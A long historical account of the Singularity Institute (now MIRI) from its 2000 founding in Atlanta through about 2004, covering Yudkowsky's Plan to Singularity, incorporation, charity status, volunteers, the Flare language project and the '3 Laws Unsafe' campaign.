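# How the Singularity Institute grew from Atlanta to Silicon Valley, 2000–2008

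## The founders and their plan before the institute existed

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence is an American nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded in Atlanta, Georgia, in July 2000. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2013. The founders meant to build an artificial intelligence smarter than any human. Over its first eight years, the institute gained paid staff, outside donors and an annual public conference, and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. The three founders knew each other through a mailing list and started from a very long plan that one of them had put on the web on New Year's Day 2000.

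The founders used *the Singularity* to mean the creation by technology of an intelligence greater than ours. The idea came from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that this was imminent and would change the world as much as the rise of human life had. Other people used the word for any graph of progress that shoots up to infinity, a usage that Yudkowsky rejected as a confusion in a July 2001 post, *Re: What is the singularity?* The founders hoped to reach the Singularity by building a *seed AI*, a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence for the next redesign, and so on past the human level. *Friendly AI* is the institute's term for an AI whose goals are and remain benevolent towards humans, a subject Yudkowsky treated at length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001),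 about a year after the founding. All these ideas drew on *transhumanism*, the view that people should use technology to extend human abilities and lifespan beyond their present limits.

### Three people on a mailing list

Yudkowsky, born on 11 September 1979, was twenty at the founding and self-taught. His parents, he recalls on his personal website, were early adopters of technology, and he was online from a young age. By 2000, all he had to show was his writing. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, when he was seventeen, and published the first "Coding a Transhuman AI", a design for a thinking machine, in 1998. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) offered what he called educated guesses about life after the Singularity. None of this writing earned him money. He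 has since disowned it, asking readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person who happens to share his name. Elsewhere on his website, he moves the cut-off to 2002. His early texts are therefore good evidence of what the founders intended in 2000, but not of what he thinks now.

Much less is on record about Brian Atkins. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute, calls him an internet entrepreneur but does not name a business or explain where his money came from. No source from the time has turned up that gives either detail. The gap is awkward because he went on to co-found the institute and donate to it.

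Most of what is known about Sabine Stoeckel comes from one email. Sabine Atkins (2000), in *Introducing another Atkins*, told the Extropians mailing list on 14 September 2000 that she was thirty, came from Fürth in Bavaria, and had worked as a foreign language correspondent. She was switching to web development and system administration. She had subscribed to the list since the end of 1998, mostly as a silent reader, and had met her husband Brian on it. She had moved to the United States only that July, the month the institute was founded, and her immigration papers were still pending when she signed the email as a director of the institute.

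The Extropians list belonged to the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist group driven mainly by Max More, a philosopher from Bristol. "Extropy" was its word for the opposite of entropy. The Observer (1995) described the Extropians as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians who wanted to go beyond the limits of biology. The list had once been open only to paying members, who could not copy posts to outsiders. In *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) was horrified to learn from another subscriber that nobody had archived the early posts.

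By the late 1990s, a teenager without credentials could use the list to argue with the people whose ideas he had taken up. In September 1998 its members spent two weeks debating Vinge's Singularity, with Vinge taking part. A selection of fifteen posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) includes two by Yudkowsky, then nineteen, along with posts by Vinge, the economist Robin Hanson and the programmer Hal Finney. Yudkowsky and Atkins met on the list. Wikipedia gives no date for their meeting. According to its article, both men had been on the list for several years and founded the institute after extended discussions about the risk and opportunity of smarter-than-human intelligence.

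### From the Extropians list to SL4

Yudkowsky wanted a narrower forum, so in *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) he announced a mailing list for people who called themselves Singularitarians, meaning that they worked to bring about the Singularity rather than merely expecting it. He approved each subscriber himself. The announcement, dated 5 April 1999, set the launch for 11 April; the *Timeline* gives 11 March, which is hard to reconcile with an announcement made in April. In September 1999 these subscribers were the first to hear of the plan he published the following January.

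The SL4 mailing list followed, with its first email sent on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline*. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale on which Yudkowsky ranked ideas about future technology by how far they were from what people already accepted. An early subscriber recalled long afterwards, in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, that most people cannot think coherently about technology several shock levels above what they know, so those who could needed somewhere to talk among themselves. The account fits how the list worked. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and said that it preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again. The institute later posted its news there and found many of its supporters among the readers.

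### What the Plan called for

The New Year's Day document was "The Plan to Singularity". Yudkowsky (2000) announced it to the Extropians in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* as a 403-kilobyte file covering technology, strategy and costs. He kept editing it until April 2001, so some of the wording in the later version may not be from January 2000. But the announcement's table of contents already lists all seven sections on a "Singularity Institute", under the same headings as the later version.

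A deadline shaped nearly every part of the proposed organization. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) expected molecular nanotechnology around 2010 or sooner, followed by a war that could kill everyone. He thought a seed AI had to come first, by 2010 and preferably by 2005, and he did not think humanity was in a position to be choosy about what kind of Singularity it got. He argued that no private team could write a mind that fast, so he proposed releasing a programming language, Flare, and an AI architecture, Aicore, as open-source software. Anyone could read and improve the code, businesses would find uses for it, and an industry would do most of the development. The institute would handle administration, pay for the first prototype, give the volunteer programmers a website and legal cover, and eventually fund the small team that built the seed AI itself.

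He planned the institute's growth in stages based on how much money it had, and gave no dates because he thought getting money was mostly luck. If Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Netscape, offered ten million dollars, the institute should skip straight to the ten-million-dollar stage.

| Stage | Money | People and work | Premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | $1,000 to $12,000, for legal fees | A board; volunteers for a small website | None |
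| Short term | $100,000 to $1 million | At least two full-time developers, one of them Yudkowsky | Perhaps a shared location, with staff working at home |
| Mid-term | About $10 million | Development teams, a paid evangelist, one or two writers, conventions | Central offices |
| Long term | $100 million to $1 billion or more | Work on the final seed AI, cognitive science, mass publicity | Offices in Silicon Valley and a small nanotechnology laboratory |

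Yudkowsky said that even the order of magnitude of these figures was a guess, and complained that he could find almost no financial histories of nonprofits online. His only point of comparison was the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit in Palo Alto that had spent $404,000 in 1997 and listed eleven staff in 1999. Before starting, he wanted about $100,000 in hand and $300,000 in prospect, enough to survive three years. Without any funding, he had three possible part-time volunteers. He was also using the Plan to seek a salary for himself, and warned that his own work would soon become "very part-time" unless somebody funded it.

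He expected the money to come from private foundations and from rich individuals, mostly in Silicon Valley. He much preferred the individuals, because a person who believes in the cause will pay for whatever matters most at the time, while a foundation usually pays for a particular project that suits its charter. If no foundation would fund general AI, he was prepared as a last resort to build a program that taught children mathematics and to develop Aicore in the process. He expected little from small gifts, since even charities that solicit them typically get 80 percent of their funds from a few large donors, and he thought paid membership wasn't worth the effort. His main strategy was to find one donor wealthy enough that nobody had to worry about money.

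Yudkowsky did not want to ask volunteers for heavy sacrifices either. He argued that people working full-time on the Singularity should earn a salary like anyone else, because asking for sacrifices used up their commitment in place of money.

### A board that could not stop the engineers

The oddest part of the Plan's organizational design concerns the board of directors, who are legally responsible for governing a nonprofit. Yudkowsky described a nightmare scenario in which the seed AI is ready to run, but the board consists of funders who liked the idea without quite believing in it, and they lose their nerve or demand changes to the design. His remedy was to make the institute easy to leave. The code would be open, and staff contracts would let everyone quit together without penalty and take the contact lists with them. The institute would also publish its accounts, including salaries.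 If the board interfered too much, the engineers could set up a second institute, provided they found a funder for it.

Yudkowsky partly saw the obvious weakness of this scheme, which protects the engineers from a foolish board but doesn't protect anyone else if the engineers are foolish. He answered that designing the AI's goals was an engineering question, that whoever best understood the machine was unlikely to do anything blatantly suicidal, and that leaving the question to a board or a vote would only invite governments and television commentators to claim a say as well. This gives little reassurance to a reader who doubts that an AI's builders will see its dangers, but it explains why he wanted most directors to be committed Singularitarians and treated their money or standing as secondary. He considered a separate advisory board, with no governing power, to give the institute a reputation.

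Yudkowsky could think of only two people with enough conviction to be directors, himself included. Both would probably be employees, and as he understood California law, employees could fill no more than 49 percent of a board. The other candidates lived all over the world, so the board would have to meet online. He also did not want to run the institute. It needed a founder who would file the tax returns, telephone foundations and talk to donors, and he wrote that he was "extremely reluctant" to be that person because he lacked the personality for it and his job was Aicore. He asked readers to suggest someone better.

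### Why a nonprofit

Yudkowsky wanted the institute to be a 501(c)(3) public charity, a US nonprofit that pays no federal income tax and whose donors can deduct their gifts. He reasoned that foundations almost never give grants to anything else, and that a charity would be an obvious place for sympathizers to send money.

He argued against starting a company because it would take too long and had a 90 percent chance of failing. By the time the firm had gone public and could turn to its real purpose, he thought, "the planet will probably have fried". Investors would insist on keeping the code secret, which would leave the project with ten paid developers when it might have had one paid developer and a thousand volunteers. They were also unlikely to back people who saw profit as a side effect of ending the human condition. He did not object to profit itself, and imagined a separate company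 that would sell support for Flare and make some Singularitarians rich.

A university post does not come up in that argument, and no statement by the founders from the time explains why they passed over one. Presumably, a self-taught twenty-year-old would have had trouble getting one. The reasons for choosing a charity are also Yudkowsky's alone. It is unknown what Atkins, who might have backed a company at that point, thought of the choice.

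### What became obsolete

The Plan lasted eight months. On 18 May 2000, in time for a Foresight gathering, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a rewritten theory of seed AI in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*. On 1 September, some weeks after the founding, he declared large parts of the Plan obsolete. The sections on how to set up an institute were no longer needed because the institute now existed. He dropped the other parts because he believed he now understood the problem better. A seed AI might need far fewer resources than he had thought, so perhaps it did not need an industry. A private research team would build it in three stages, and the institute no longer planned to develop it as open source. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder.

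The plan to close the code weakened the case for a charity, since Yudkowsky had rejected investors largely because they would close it. A charity still had the advantage that it could receive tax-deductible gifts and avoid investors. The plan did more damage to the engineers' escape route, which had depended on code that anyone could take and continue developing.

It also narrowed the institute's purpose. When Natasha Vita-More, another Extropian, asked on the list whether the new body would do research on the coming Singularity or exercise a belief system, Yudkowsky replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." On 3 September, Brian Atkins (2000) added in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal* that John Smart, who ran the website Singularity Watch, was taking care of the "other stuff", meaning spreading the idea, studying it and eventually holding conferences.

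## Incorporation, first board and charity status

Almost a year before the institute existed, Yudkowsky (1999) asked other mailing-list subscribers how the Extropy Institute, the Foresight Institute and similar groups had started (*History of ExI and Foresight?*). He wanted to know how large the first group was, where the early funders came from, how the founders incorporated, and what the charters said. He wrote that readers could guess why he was asking but shouldn't take it as a promise. Between July 2000 and April 2001, he and the Atkinses registered their own corporation, gave it a board, and obtained charity status.

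### A corporation in Georgia

Founders create a nonprofit corporation by filing articles of incorporation, usually a short document, with a state government. This makes the organization a legal person separate from its founders. Once incorporated, the institute could open a bank account, sign contracts, employ people and receive money in its own name. It had no shares, so nobody owned it or could sell it. A second document, the bylaws, sets a corporation's internal rules, such as the number of directors, how they are chosen and how they vote.

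The 2005 copy of the Wikipedia article *Yudkowsky* pointed readers to the articles of incorporation and bylaws from the founding in Atlanta. Neither document has turned up, so the size of the original board, the directors' terms and the procedure for removing a director are unknown. The articles of incorporation would also show what purpose the founders gave the state in July 2000, shortly before they abandoned much of the Plan.

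The Georgia Nonprofit Corporation Code governed the institute, according to its "About" page, as quoted in the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. California's limit on employees' board seats, which had worried Yudkowsky in the Plan, therefore did not apply, though there is no sign that the founders chose Georgia for this reason.

The institute's "About" page gives 27 July 2000 as the date of incorporation, while the 2005 Wikipedia copy gives 22 July as the founding date. The 27th is the better date because it comes from the institute and refers to a specific legal event. Also, 22 July was a Saturday, when a state office was probably not processing filings, while the 27th was a Thursday. One guess is that the founders signed the papers that Saturday and the state accepted them the following week.

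Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, a short biography on a website for essays by scientists, dates the founding to 2001. This must be wrong, because Yudkowsky and Sabine Atkins were signing emails on the institute's behalf in September 2000. The biography may instead give the year the institute became a charity.

### Who counts as a founder

The "About" page says that Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky incorporated the institute. The 2005 Wikipedia copy credits only Brian Atkins and Yudkowsky. Other accounts call Yudkowsky the sole founder and the Atkinses his funders. The Singularity Institute's own history, from about 2011, again credits all three, describing Yudkowsky as an AI researcher and both Atkinses as internet entrepreneurs. "Internet entrepreneur" doesn't quite fit Sabine, who was only just moving into web development in 2000.

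Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins were all founders, if a founder is someone who set up the legal body. The shorter lists seem to be based instead on whose ideas or money the institute relied on. Yudkowsky supplied nearly all the published ideas, so later writers understandably came to treat the Atkinses as backers. But Brian was a founder as well as a donor, and Sabine was acting as a director within weeks of the incorporation.

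### The first board

A nonprofit's board appoints its officers, typically a president, secretary and treasurer, who carry out the board's decisions. The same person can be a director, an officer and a paid employee. The institute's tax returns for 2000 and 2001 would settle who held which post, but later histories do not reproduce their lists of directors and officers, so what follows comes from email signatures and scattered remarks.

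Sabine Atkins is the only person called a director in a source from 2000. Yudkowsky (2000) signed his reply to Natasha Vita-More on 3 September as "Research Fellow", and he used the title again the following April. That title doesn't show whether he sat on the board, but the returns for 2002 to 2005 treat him as an officer. Brian Atkins very probably sat on the board, but this is an inference from his role in incorporating and funding the institute.

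Changes to the board up to 2008 are even harder to trace. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a later copy of the Wikipedia article, lists the inventor Ray Kurzweil as a director but does not give the date he joined. He had been on the advisory board since 2004, so he became a director between 2004 and 2011, possibly after 2008. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the news organization ProPublica's database of nonprofits, lists officers only from 2014, when Yudkowsky was a director and the secretary. Inferring the early board from that list would be risky.

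Job titles add to the confusion. Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004 and Michael Anissimov became advocacy director a month later, but these management posts did not by themselves carry a vote on the board. A place on the advisory board did not carry one either. The *Timeline* overstates the adviser's role when it describes the investor Peter Thiel as becoming part of the institute's leadership by joining the advisory board in February 2006.

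### Founder, funder and employee

The institute's early funder was a co-founder who, according to the 2005 Wikipedia copy, shared Yudkowsky's belief that people could build a self-improving AI within a few decades. The funder's wife was a director, and the only researcher was also a founder and later an officer. The Plan had warned about half-convinced funders, but the institute did not start with any, and a revolt by its funders was about as unlikely as Yudkowsky could have made it.

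The drawback was that the people responsible for checking the institute's research had also founded it to do that research. If the board consisted of just the three founders, the Atkinses could outvote Yudkowsky on anything, including his pay and whether he kept his job. They would have had little use for that power, because the institute had no second official researcher until June 2004, and dismissing Yudkowsky before then would have left it with no research. Yudkowsky needed the institute's money to work full-time. Either side could have stopped the project, but neither was well placed to correct the other on technical matters, and there is no evidence of an independent director who could have done so.

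From 2002 to 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants. It stated in its returns that no public funds went into them because he was also an officer. "Public funds" could mean government money, which the institute is not known to have had, or gifts from the general public. If it meant gifts from the public, the grant money must have come from insiders. The obvious candidate would be co-founder Brian Atkins, who would then, in effect, have been paying Yudkowsky through the charity.

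None of this was improper in itself. US law allows a charity to pay its officers a reasonable amount for their work, and many small charities begin with a founder and a friend who has money. The law forbids passing the charity's surplus to insiders, but it does not require the board to include anyone skeptical of the project.

### Becoming a public charity

Incorporating in Georgia did not exempt the institute from federal income tax or allow donors to deduct their gifts. For that, it had to apply to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, on Form 1023. The institute's application has not turned up either, but *ASF 1023*, the application of the Apache Software Foundation, an open-source software nonprofit founded in March 1999, gives an idea of the questions. Applicants had to give their date of incorporation, the end of their accounting year and the section of the tax code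 under which they sought exemption. They also had to say whether they had applied before and whether they would have to file yearly returns.

An applicant for 501(c)(3) status also needs a purpose that the law recognizes, such as a religious, educational, charitable, scientific or literary one, according to ProPublica. The institute presumably applied as a scientific or educational body, and ProPublica's database now classes it under science and technology research.

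On 8 April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that the IRS had recognized the institute as a 501(c)(3) public charity. That was a Sunday, so the IRS must have made the decision at least slightly earlier. The process had taken a little over eight months from incorporation.

Donors could now give by check or PayPal and deduct the gift from their taxable income. The institute could also approach private foundations. It was a public charity, a status meant for organizations with fairly broad support. A charity funded by one family would normally be a private foundation, with stricter rules. Because the institute had a wealthy co-founder, this was a reason to look for other donors.

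The announcement was well timed, since the people most likely to give would learn that their gifts were deductible just before meeting in Palo Alto. Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a longer notice from Yudkowsky that same month, mentioned a session on the Singularity at the Foresight Gathering that weekend. The first donors under the new status, and the amounts they gave, are not on record. The *Timeline* quotes the institute's news page as saying that it "is now accepting donations", which suggests that it had not asked the public for money before. Foundations do not seem to have responded quickly, since the undated "About" page, written after the exemption, describes individual donors as the institute's only source of funds.

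### What the returns made public

As a tax-exempt charity, the institute had to report its income, spending, officers and purpose to the IRS each year on Form 990. Smaller organizations can file a shorter version, Form 990-EZ, which ProPublica says is currently open to those with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets. The institute used the short form for its first return, for 2000, and noted that it had been incorporated that July and had no financial history for 1996 to 1999.

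Anyone may inspect these returns, and the IRS instructions for 2000 warn organizations that some people use the form as their main or only source of information about a nonprofit. The instructions make the list of contributors public only for political organizations under section 527 of the tax code, so a charity's return can show how much money came in without revealing who gave it. The institute sometimes named donors anyway. Its May 2004 bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, has an item on the donors for March and April.

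The law now required much of the openness that the Plan had promised about accounts and salaries, at least the salaries of officers. The *Transparency and Financials* page on MIRI's current website lists the institute's returns for every year from 2000 to 2022.

### From "Friendly" to "safe, stable"

On Form 990, organizations state their "primary exempt purpose", the aim that justifies their tax status. According to the *Timeline*, the institute's stated purpose from 2000 to 2006 was "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". This was unusually direct for a charity, because the institute said it would build an AI rather than study AI or educate the public about it. The Foresight notice puts the long-term purpose even more bluntly, as "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching a seed AI.

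The word "Friendly" appears on the return for 2000, which the institute would have completed after the end of that year, around the time Yudkowsky was writing *Creating Friendly AI*. The return is good evidence of how the institute described itself by 2001, but weaker evidence of what the three founders intended when they incorporated in July 2000. The missing articles of incorporation would be a better guide. The 2011 Wikipedia copy says the institute was founded "to develop safe artificial intelligence software", but this wording probably reflects a later emphasis.

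In 2007 the institute's stated purpose became "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can handle a wide range of problems, as people can, instead of one narrow task. The *Timeline* dates the change to May 2007, but it cites the return for 2007, which the institute could not have completed until the year was over, so the year is more reliable than the month.

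The new wording seems to have changed the institute's vocabulary more than its aim. The *Timeline* describes it as a shift towards making sure that AI systems stay in line with human values, but "Friendly" already meant that. The institute replaced its own term, which outsiders could easily take to mean "polite", with ordinary engineering words. It still intended to build the AI. Its purpose did not soften until 2010, when it changed to developing "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI and supporting a research community.

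### The Canadian association

The 2001 exemption mainly helped people who paid tax in the United States. Canadians needed a charity that their own tax authority recognized, and in 2004 Michael Roy Ames formed one for them. *Yudkowsky* describes it as a Canadian branch, SIAI-CA, meant to let Canadian donors benefit from tax relief. By November 2005 the Canada Revenue Agency had recognized it as a charitable organization. It still appears in the 2011 copy of the article. It is unclear how much the branch raised, how it passed money on to the American institute, and whether the directors in the United States had any say over it.

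## Volunteers and an organization run over the internet

Michael Roy Ames, who formed the Canadian association, was one of the institute's volunteers. Yudkowsky was its only full-time worker in 2001, and it did not hire a manager until March 2004. Until then, it depended on volunteers for much of the work besides his research. It operated "primarily over the Internet", according to the 2011 copy of *Singularity Institute*. It looked for volunteers on mailing lists and at transhumanist events, and communicated with them by email and in chat rooms.

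### More offers than tasks

In April 2001 the institute had several offers of help but almost no work to give volunteers. Adrian Tymes, a subscriber to the Extropians list who had built complex systems, had offered to write part of the software in Yudkowsky's plan. Yudkowsky had asked him to wait until the notes were ready. On 19 April, Yudkowsky told the list that the institute had one full-time worker and "that one full-time guy has other priorities". He was still too busy with Friendly AI to write the notes.

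Yudkowsky wrote in the same email that Ben Goertzel of Webmind, an AI company, had recently asked him how to build a Friendly version of its system. He set aside his other work and wrote Goertzel a paper with diagrams in about a week. Webmind then collapsed, and the institute lost the test case it had been cultivating.

Tymes thought the institute had caused its own labor shortage. In a message that another subscriber quoted, he argued that Yudkowsky should publish even partial notes, because others could then see what was missing and because a designer who keeps everything in his head can fool himself into thinking it is organized. In a follow-up, Tymes predicted that Yudkowsky would remain the only full-time worker until he let others help. Tymes wanted running code, or at least a framework for it, where everyone could see it.

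This was a fair description of the bottleneck, but publishing the notes would have been harder than Tymes made it sound. Yudkowsky had yet to write much of the material, and writing it would have taken time from the research the institute considered most urgent. The institute had also dropped its plan to develop the seed AI as open source, so it had less reason to put a working design on the web.

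Volunteers could still read the draft of *Creating Friendly AI* that Yudkowsky had released the day before this exchange, and Atkins asked supporters to comment on it. He suggested, with a smiley, that anyone whose comment made it into the text might get a free lunch in Atlanta. He signed the email as "Director", which is better evidence that he sat on the board than his role in founding the institute is. Mitchell Porter, another subscriber, advised impatient programmers to pick a module that any seed AI would need and write it in whatever language they liked, without waiting for instructions.

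Two days later, Gonzalez (2001), a web developer who had lost his job a month earlier, offered in *full-time open-source AI volunteer* to work full-time without pay. He wanted to work on Yudkowsky's "Coding a Transhuman AI" and to stay involved after he found a new job. It is unclear whether the institute gave him any work. His name does not appear on the team list of its one open programming project, which began that summer.

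### Flare

Flare was the programming language that Yudkowsky had wanted since the Plan. It would have stored programs, their data and ideally their running state as XML, a text format made of labeled elements nested inside one another. Anyone can add an element to an XML document without breaking what is already there, so a programmer could have attached new information to any part of a program. The institute called this "annotative" programming. A seed AI has to read and rewrite its own code, and Yudkowsky expected this design to make that easier.

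By April 2001 Flare was no longer essential, and Atkins called it "nice if you got it, but not absolutely necessary". The institute planned to start coding its AI in Python late that year and switch to Flare if it ever became usable. Atkins wanted to write the Flare specification over the summer and then hand the project to a full-time, possibly unpaid manager.

The institute settled for someone part-time. On 16 July, Yudkowsky (2001) reported in *PROJ: Flare* that a programmer in Atlanta was interested in leading the project as a volunteer and had "substantial hours open". There was still no funding. Yudkowsky invited other candidates but acknowledged that living in Atlanta was a big advantage, because he could explain the language in person and write less down. He also collected the names of programmers who might join from elsewhere, and warned that the official start might be some way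 off.

It came a week later, on 23 July. KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001) named the leader as the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin, presumably the volunteer from Atlanta. According to its website, the Flare Project had a team of five:

| Member | Role |
|---|---|
| Dmitriy Myshkin | Project manager |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Specifications and architecture |
| Mike Li | Senior architect |
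| Michael Baj | Software engineer |
| Richard Walker | Software engineer |

The project cost the institute very little. SourceForge, a site for open-source software, hosted it, and the company ePoet.com donated the flare.org domain, which the institute secured that December. The Singularity Institute (2001) created the project's license by replacing the names in the Python 2.2 license.

Myshkin answered only to the board of directors, which was unusual formal independence for a volunteer. But Yudkowsky had conceived the language and was still writing its specifications, so Myshkin could hardly have made much progress without him.

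The team hoped to write its first line of code in late August. Its ambitions were much larger than its resources. The foreword to the Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) is titled "Earth needs Flare", and the institute expected the language to solve problems that no other language realistically could. It is unclear how much code the team wrote.

Sources disagree about when Flare ended. According to the 2005 copy of the Wikipedia article *Yudkowsky*, the institute "quietly shelved" it less than a year after the launch, so by July 2002. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the official cancellation to 2003, citing an SL4 wiki page dated 2007. Both could be right if work stopped in 2002 and the institute officially canceled the project the next year. No announcement from either year has turned up, but 2002 seems the better date for the end of the work because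 the 2005 account is closer to the events.

According to the 2005 account, the institute dropped Flare because its "analysts" had concluded that inventing a language to tackle AI only reflected ignorance of the theory behind the problem. Yudkowsky was the only official researcher at the time, so this was probably his conclusion. The 2011 copy says that the institute turned its attention to Friendly AI. Neither reason has much to do with the volunteers. The institute had recruited programmers for Flare even though it could already do without the language.

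The institute had little programming work for volunteers. Atkins had planned for it to begin coding its AI in late 2001, but in May 2004 it was still not ready to start. By then its policy was not to start a project that might endanger humanity until it had proof that the result would be good for everyone. The remaining work for volunteers was writing, web design, publicity, and explaining the institute's ideas to newcomers.

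### A coordinator and a meeting

For publicity, the institute relied on people who happened to be going to the right event. On the evening of Wednesday, 28 August 2002, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Anyone going to Worldcon?*, asked the Extropians list whether somebody could hand out a few hundred flyers at that weekend's World Science Fiction Convention in San Jose. Vernor Vinge was the guest of honor, so the audience was well suited to the flyers. One subscriber contacted a friend who might be going and promised to ask others, and Yudkowsky apologized again for the "absurd last-minuteness". There is no record of whether anyone handed out the flyers.

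Yudkowsky offered to pay for the printing himself rather than wait to clear the cost with "the rest of the Board". The phrase implies that he was a director by then.

On 6 September 2002, nine days after the flyer email, the institute appointed Christian Rovner as its volunteer coordinator. A coordinator could keep track of who was available and ask them earlier, though nothing links the appointment to the scramble over Worldcon.

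The institute then gave volunteers more to work with. On 1 October, Yudkowsky (2002) announced a new website in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*. It had two introductions to the Singularity, answers to common questions, a page on why small donations matter and twelve short articles on subjects from seed AI to nanotechnology. Newcomers no longer had to start with a book-length treatise, and volunteers had something short to send to friends. Yudkowsky did not say who wrote the new pages. On 7 October, the institute announced a mailing list for volunteers, which separated their work from the general debate on SL4.

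Volunteers also met every Sunday at 7 p.m. Eastern Standard Time in a text chat room on the institute's own server, where they planned and divided up work. The time suited Americans better than Europeans, since it was midnight in London. The meetings were running by May 2004, but it is unclear when they began.

SL4 also held chats, the first in February 2002 on a server lent by the Extropy Institute. By that November they took place on the first Wednesday of each month, as Yudkowsky told subscribers in *SL4 CHAT*. According to SL4's 2004 chat page, its server shared a machine with the Extropy Institute and several other groups. It also stated that these groups had no affiliation with SL4, though many of the same people used the different rooms. This overlap made it easy for a newcomer to one group to find the others, but it also meant that the Singularity Institute kept appealing to people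 who had mostly heard of it already.

### Whether Rovner had a salary

The 2005 Wikipedia copy describes Rovner as a "full-time" volunteer coordinator. It also calls Tyler Emerson, who became executive director in March 2004, the institute's second full-time employee. If Yudkowsky was the first, Rovner was not an employee and probably worked full-time without pay.

Rovner was probably unpaid, though someone might have counted him as the first employee by leaving out Yudkowsky, whom the institute paid through research grants. In May 2004 the institute listed Rovner among its volunteers and especially thanked him for making "tangible progress each week for eight weeks", which would be odd praise for a salaried full-time worker. No record of a payment to him has turned up. "Full-time" may also exaggerate his hours.

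### Nine names in a bulletin

The best evidence of how many volunteers the Singularity Institute had comes from *The SIAI Voice*, the bulletin that Emerson sent out on 18 May 2004. In it, the institute credited "considerable volunteer help" for its progress in March and April and thanked nine people: Rovner, Ames, Anissimov, Tyrone Pow, Tommy McCabe, Shilpa Kukunooru, Nick Hay, Manny Halos and Joshua Amy.

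Probably about nine people did regular work, though others may have helped in ways too small to mention. Of the nine, Rovner coordinated the volunteers, and Anissimov became advocacy director on 7 April, partway through the period. The other seven, including Ames, were ordinary volunteers, and the bulletin does not describe what any of them did.

The institute could entrust public work to a volunteer such as Anissimov. In 2003, while still unpaid, he gave a talk on smarter-than-human intelligence at TransVision, the World Transhumanist Association's yearly conference, held that year at Yale. The institute made him advocacy director after he had volunteered for two years. Hiring from among its volunteers was a cheap way for a small organization to choose staff, since it could watch people work before offering them a job.

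None of the nine appears among the named donors for March and April, although one donor was anonymous. Giving money could also lead to a role. Michael Wilson, a British software engineer who had just given $200, became an associate researcher in June.

The institute had also begun to advertise specific tasks. One page of its website listed what volunteers had contributed, and another listed what it needed next. This was an improvement on April 2001, when people had offered to help and the institute had no list to show them. Emerson's bulletin quoted the businessman W. Clement Stone to the effect that if you tell everyone what you want to do, somebody will want to help. But the institute still fitted jobs to whoever volunteered. *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, an appeal from after the move to California, invited people to show their skills and then "jointly brainstorm"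 what they might do. By then the institute was offering them a summer working with others in person in the Bay Area.

### "3 Laws Unsafe"

The institute's most visible volunteer project was tied to the film *I, Robot*, which 20th Century Fox was due to release on 16 July 2004. The film took its title from Isaac Asimov's stories about robots governed by three laws. A robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm. It must obey humans unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Many people thought the laws were a workable way to make AI safe, even though Asimov's own stories often show them failing. The institute wanted to use the film to argue that the laws would not work.

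By 10 May, when a blogger reposted the Singularity Institute's *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), the institute was asking for help with a website. In the bulletin eight days later, it sought writers, designers who could build the site as a blog, and promoters who could get it high in the search results for words related to the film. It called the work urgent because of the film's "early July" release, though the same notice gave the release date as 16 July.

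People were discussing the idea before the site existed. In *"3 Laws Unsafe" by the Singularity Institute*, a post to the Extropians' newer chat list, Tymes (2004) soon disputed whether programming languages change the meaning of their commands over time. He pointed out that the question was irrelevant because Asimov's laws are in human language, whose meanings do shift.

The site opened at asimovlaws.com on 14 July, according to the 2005 Wikipedia copy. That was about nine weeks after the call began to circulate and two days before the film's release. In the Singularity Institute's press release, also titled *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), Emerson called the film "a wonderful chance to engage more people" on the promise and dangers of AI. The institute does not appear to have published a list of who built the site, so it is unclear how much of the work volunteers did.

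The project suited volunteers much better than Flare had. The film gave them a fixed deadline, and a designer, a writer and a promoter could each work separately. A reader of Asimov could write about the flaws in the laws without waiting for Yudkowsky's notes. But some of the credit for finishing on time may belong to Emerson, because the institute by then had a full-time manager, which it had lacked in 2001.

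On the day the film opened, the popular weblog Boing Boing ran a notice by Emerson (2004) promoting the site, and the Foresight Institute's website carried a similar one (Emerson, in *singularity institute on 3 laws*). These notices are weak evidence of public interest because he wrote them himself. A link from Slashdot, a widely read technology site, probably brought in more strangers. On Physics Forums, a member with the username Ontoplankton started a thread about the site's articles and asked for opinions on AI safety.

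The 2005 Wikipedia copy describes the site as successful and widely discussed but gives no visitor numbers. There is no count of how many readers later volunteered or donated.

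## The first managers and paid staff

On 30 April 2003, Yudkowsky told SL4 that the institute needed an executive director to run its operations and raise money. It also needed bright programmers, and he planned to attract them with a book on rationality, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He had wanted such a manager since he wrote the Plan. The institute found one ten months after the SL4 post, but finding the programmers took much longer.

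### Without a manager

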